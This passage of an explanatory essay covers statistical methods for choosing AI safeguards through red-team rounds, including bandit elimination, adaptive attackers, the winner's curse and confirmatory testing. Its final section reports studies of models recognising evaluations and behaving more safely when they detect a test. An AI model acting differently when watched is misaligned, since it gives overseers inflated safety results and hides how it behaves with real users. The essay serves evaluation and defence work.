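Changes that affect all candidates equally don't cause this problem. Survivors get the same number of trials in every round, so a shared decline cancels when the team subtracts one average from another. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) gives a regret bound for a randomized form of elimination, and the bound depends only on the gaps between candidates, however often the block rates themselves change. The decline cancels only for candidates that face the same testers at the same time, so a dropped candidate's 70% from round one isn't comparable with a survivor's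 65% from round three.

The order of testing matters too. *Random Shuffling and Resets for the Non-stationary Stochastic Bandit Problem* (Allesiardo, Féraud and Maillard, 2016) gives an example with two candidates. The better one's success rate alternates between 0.6 and 1 while the other's alternates between 0.4 and 0.8, so the better one is always ahead by 0.2. If a learner alternates between them, starting with the better one, it measures the better one only at 0.6 and the other only at 0.8, and it eventually drops the better one. Shuffling the order in every sweep solves this. Hoeffding's bound requires independent results but not identical distributions, so shuffled elimination keeps its usual guarantee as long as the best candidate's average lead stays positive after a short opening period. For 64 candidates and δ = 5%, that period is about seven trials of each.

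The elimination margin also gives some protection. After 224 trials it is 0.20, so a candidate that trails the leader by 0.1 throughout round one has only about a 2% chance of being dropped when compared with that leader. Sequential halving has no such margin because it always drops half the candidates.

A team that expects more learning can eliminate candidates later by widening the margin with an allowance for expected change. Running more trials before the first cut isn't enough, because the margin shrinks as trials accumulate. With an allowance of 0.1, the margin after 224 trials is 0.30, and by the normal approximation round one still removes about 54 of the 55 candidates that trail by 0.4.

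Averages over several rounds can hide a decline. If a safeguard blocks 90% of its first 224 attacks and 70% of the next 670, it averages 75% overall and ranks ahead of a rival that blocks 74% throughout. Comparing safeguards on only the newest round's results avoids this, and on a quadrupling schedule it discards only about a quarter of the data.

If the best candidate may actually change, the search must be able to reconsider dropped candidates. Allesiardo and colleagues restart the whole search at random moments. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) describes a later method that occasionally retests dropped candidates to detect changes. With either method, the learner can never stop exploring. In the bounds of Allesiardo and colleagues, regret then grows roughly with √T instead of log T. A team with three rounds has too few to restart the search, but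 it can repeat the spot check suggested for automated judges, with 30 new attacks on each of the 55 dropped candidates. This takes 1,650 trials and no extra waiting, though it detects only large reversals.

To make the comparison fairer, the team records every attack that any tester invents and replays it against all the remaining safeguards. Testers should put equal effort into attacking each safeguard, or the one they attacked most will look worst. Replays can't replace live testers, who can learn from earlier attempts. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found that attackers who learn this way do better than those who follow a fixed order, especially when a safeguard makes past success rates misleading.

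### When attackers respond to the test itself

Bandit theory also covers rewards chosen by an adversary, but its results showing that a few rounds are enough no longer hold in that case. Qiao and Wu show that worst-case regret is at least on the order of the square root of the sum of the squared round lengths, even if the learner sees how every candidate would have done. For M equal rounds, this bound is T/√M. With 10,000 attacks and four rounds, it is 5,000, ignoring constants. Lowering it to 1% of all attacks would take 10,000 rounds, or one per attack, whereas about four rounds were enough with constant block rates.

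The guarantee is also weaker. It compares the learner's performance with that of the best single candidate against the same sequence of attacks. If attackers would have adapted to that candidate had the team used it, the comparison overstates how well the candidate would have performed.

A developer that wants to choose one safeguard and deploy it has a different problem. It needs to know whether the chosen safeguard will still meet a target in its next use, after the opponent has seen all the tests. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) studies this problem. Suppose a safeguard blocks 95% of attacks indefinitely against one opponent, but against another it blocks 95% for n trials and then 60%. The first n results look the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from any amount of past evidence which opponent it faces.

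A team that wants at most a 5% risk of choosing a failed safeguard must therefore have at most a 5% chance of making its selection at each possible stopping point. To select a good safeguard 95% of the time, it needs at least 19 stopping points. If it can stop only at the end of a round, three rounds give it at most a 15% chance of selecting a safeguard after testing.

Lyu and Xu's method for a single candidate, SPAR, spreads the chance of stopping over many trials:

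1. Draw a secret random number between 0 and 1.
2. After each trial, update a likelihood ratio that measures the evidence that the block rate exceeds the target.
3. Whenever the ratio rises above a small cap, reset it to the cap and add the excess to a running total.
4. Select the candidate when the total reaches the secret number.

The cap keeps the chance of stopping at any one trial below the allowed risk ε. The number of trials needed is on the order of q(1 − q)/(ε·Δ²), where q is the target and Δ is the candidate's lead over it. Cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% therefore multiplies the trials by ten, whereas in the standard model it less than doubles them. The candidate must also keep its lead throughout these trials, although each one may teach the opponent how to reduce it.

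When there are many candidates, Lyu and Xu screen each one briefly and verify only the first that passes. Apart from constants, their lower bound for 64 candidates and ε = 5% includes 192 units for screening and 20 for verification, while verifying all 64 would take 1,280. But longer screening can make selection less accurate when the opponent learns. In replays of rock-paper-scissors against an adaptive program, with a target of 55% wins, their method selected correctly 8.8% of the time with 80 rounds of play and 1.6% with 200, because the longer first screen gave the program more time to learn.

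The requirement of 19 stopping points is too severe to guide a laboratory exercise. It assumes an opponent that can defeat a safeguard between the last trial and the next use, and outside attackers don't normally see the laboratory's results. But they will start learning at launch, and no record of past tests can rule out a sudden fall in the block rate after that, so the developer has to keep measuring the safeguard in use. The developer can also, without extra effort, avoid telling testers which round is the last.

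### When the team repairs a safeguard

Elimination selects among fixed candidates. A repair creates a new candidate, designed with knowledge of earlier results, and closing one hole may open another.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a similar process in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The first rewrite often helped because the starting instructions were only one sentence long. After that, only 4% to 39% of proposed rewrites improved on the current version when the researchers checked them on 600 separate items. Engineers or much stronger models may well make better repairs, but chance would still inflate the winning scores. When the loops kept whichever version scored better on the same small test set, the final score exceeded accuracy on separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5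 points with 256.

A safeguard's old results remain valid if the team hasn't repaired it and the attackers haven't changed. The team can rerun a repaired filter on stored answers that reviewers have already labelled. Testing it on the attacks that prompted the repair shows only whether it now blocks those attacks. To estimate the new block rate, the team needs stored attacks that nobody used in designing the repair. A new prompt or training change requires new trials and new labels.

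Testing both versions of a filter on the same unused attacks takes fewer attacks than testing each on a separate sample. If the repair changes the verdict on 4% of attacks, the difference has a variance of about 0.04 per attack, compared with about 0.18 for separate samples with block rates near 90%. The paired comparison therefore needs less than a quarter as many attacks. The team should also retest the old version instead of relying on its old score. Luck may have helped that version survive earlier cuts, and an inflated score could make the team reject a real improvement. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, though their experiments didn't establish how much harm it does.

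Adding repaired candidates hardly changes the elimination margin. If the team repairs each of the nine survivors of round one and keeps the originals, it has tested 73 candidates instead of 64, which raises the required number of trials per candidate by about 1.5%. The bigger problem is that each repaired candidate starts with no trials and needs up to 3,573 of its own before the team can separate it from a rival 0.1 away. Comparisons with older candidates should use only rounds in which both were tested. A team that repairs safeguards after every round will never finish, so it should set a date after which it accepts no more changes. A repair made after that date requires at least one more round.

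### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose all 64 candidates block exactly 80% of attacks and each gets 200 trials. The highest score will average about 86%, six points above the true rate, because the team has picked the luckiest of 64 results. This excess falls by half, to about three points, if each candidate gets 800 trials. It is also about three points with only four candidates and 200 trials each.

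This inflation doesn't worsen the choice of safeguard when every candidate has had the same testing. It matters when the team reports the score to a regulator, compares it with a required block rate, or uses it to predict how many attacks will succeed after launch. In the example, a team relying on the score of 86% would expect 14% of attacks to get through, but the true rate is 20%.

AI leaderboards have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the inflation by drawing many smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranking the models on each, and measuring how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled this excess to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the two leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025,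 and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues placed 13 of the 173 models in a leading group whose order they couldn't determine from the data. A safeguard team could also report such a group and choose from it by price or speed.

The inflation on SWE-bench Verified is much smaller than in the example, partly because all the models attempted the same tasks. Testing all the safeguards against the same attacks also reduces inflation. If the 64 candidates' results have a correlation of 0.75 because some attacks are harder than others, the inflation falls from about six points to about three.

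Eliminating safeguards over several rounds reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. Medical statisticians call the corresponding design a drop-the-losers trial. In *Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean*, Bowden and Glimm (2013) simulated three-stage trials of equally good treatments and found that the winner's overall average became more biased as the number of treatments grew. Results from the final stage alone were unbiased because only one experimental treatment remained by then. Bowden and Glimm also derived a more precise unbiased estimate that uses some of the earlier data.

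The three-round plan for the 64 candidates ends with two finalists, so the last round still involves a choice. Each finalist gets 2,679 new trials in that round. If both block 80% of attacks, the winner's average over those trials alone is too high by at most about 0.4 percentage points, an error small enough for many purposes. An average that includes round one may be further off. Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues (2023), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, recommend specifying the estimation method before the trial starts, so that nobody can choose the most flattering one afterwards.

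The safest remedy is a confirmatory round. The team settles on one safeguard, runs new attacks against it alone, and reports only the new result. For a block rate near 95%, about 1,825 independent trials give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus one percentage point. The extra round adds three weeks to the project in the running example.

A team that can't wait for another round can collect the confirmatory data during the last round of selection. It runs 1,825 extra trials of each finalist, keeps the extra scores sealed until it has chosen a winner, and then opens only the winner's. With two finalists, this wastes 1,825 trials, or $18,250 at $10 each, but saves that round. This method doesn't work if the team repairs the winner afterwards.

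Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use a related method for AI systems whose developers have tuned them on a benchmark. They freeze the shortlist, then split a separate set of test items many times, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result. Averaging over the splits makes good use of the data, but it estimates the selection procedure's average performance, whereas a developer choosing once needs the score of the safeguard it will deploy. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the same distinction and recommends focusing on the bias and uncertainty of the chosen option when the experimenter won't choose again.

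The winning score can also be corrected without new trials, but this is less informative than running them. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) discusses one option, confidence intervals that hold for all candidates at once, along with several refinements. If the winner blocked 173 of 200 attacks, an ordinary one-sided 95% limit would put its true block rate above 82%, but the true rate in the example is not that high. Allowing for all 64 candidates lowers the limit to 79%.

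Another option is shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the average of all candidates. If the scores vary no more than chance would explain, the winner's estimate falls all the way to about 80%. Shrinkage can leave some bias, but *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials* notes that methods that aim to remove the bias usually have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected average.

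Even a fresh test can be too small. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused items removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points.

### When the model recognizes the test

A confirmatory round corrects for luck, but not for a model that behaves better when it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The best model rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the weakest model and 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed-source model families, the newest model did best.

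A model's written output may not reveal that it can recognize an evaluation. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts.

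It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. Anthropic reports only modest behavioural effects so far for Claude Sonnet 5, which mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Still, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

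Filters outside the model may rank the same in real use as in a test. Suppose filter A lets through 10% of attacks and filter B 20%, and the model refuses 60% of the attacks that get through in a test but only 30% in real use. The measured block rates are 96% for A and 92% for B, while the real ones are 93% and 86%. The test overstates both rates and understates the gap between them, but A still ranks first.

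Prompts and training changes are riskier because they act on the model's own behaviour. Suppose a new prompt leads the model to block 97% of attacks when it recognizes a test and 85% when it doesn't, and it recognizes half of the tests. The prompt scores 91% and beats a filter that blocks 89% in all conditions, even though the filter blocks more attacks in use (89% against 85%). More trials or rounds only make the team more confident in the wrong answer, as happens with a judge whose bias differs between candidates.

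The team can look for this problem by asking the model after each test conversation whether the conversation was an evaluation. If the detection rate is much higher under one candidate than another, the two candidates' block rates may not be comparable. Similar detection rates are reassuring but not conclusive, since the model may answer dishonestly or act on its recognition more under one candidate than the other. Li and colleagues recommend reporting such measurements alongside safety results.

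Their figures may overstate the problem for human red-teaming, because they compare ordinary use with evaluations that are mostly chat-style, with many short questions and answers. A model may find it much harder to tell a paid tester's attack from a criminal's. The most direct check is to run the finalists on a small share of live traffic, where the attacks are real. But at the earlier rate of 500 attacks in three weeks, even a service that sent all its traffic to one finalist would need about 11 weeks to collect 1,825 attacks.
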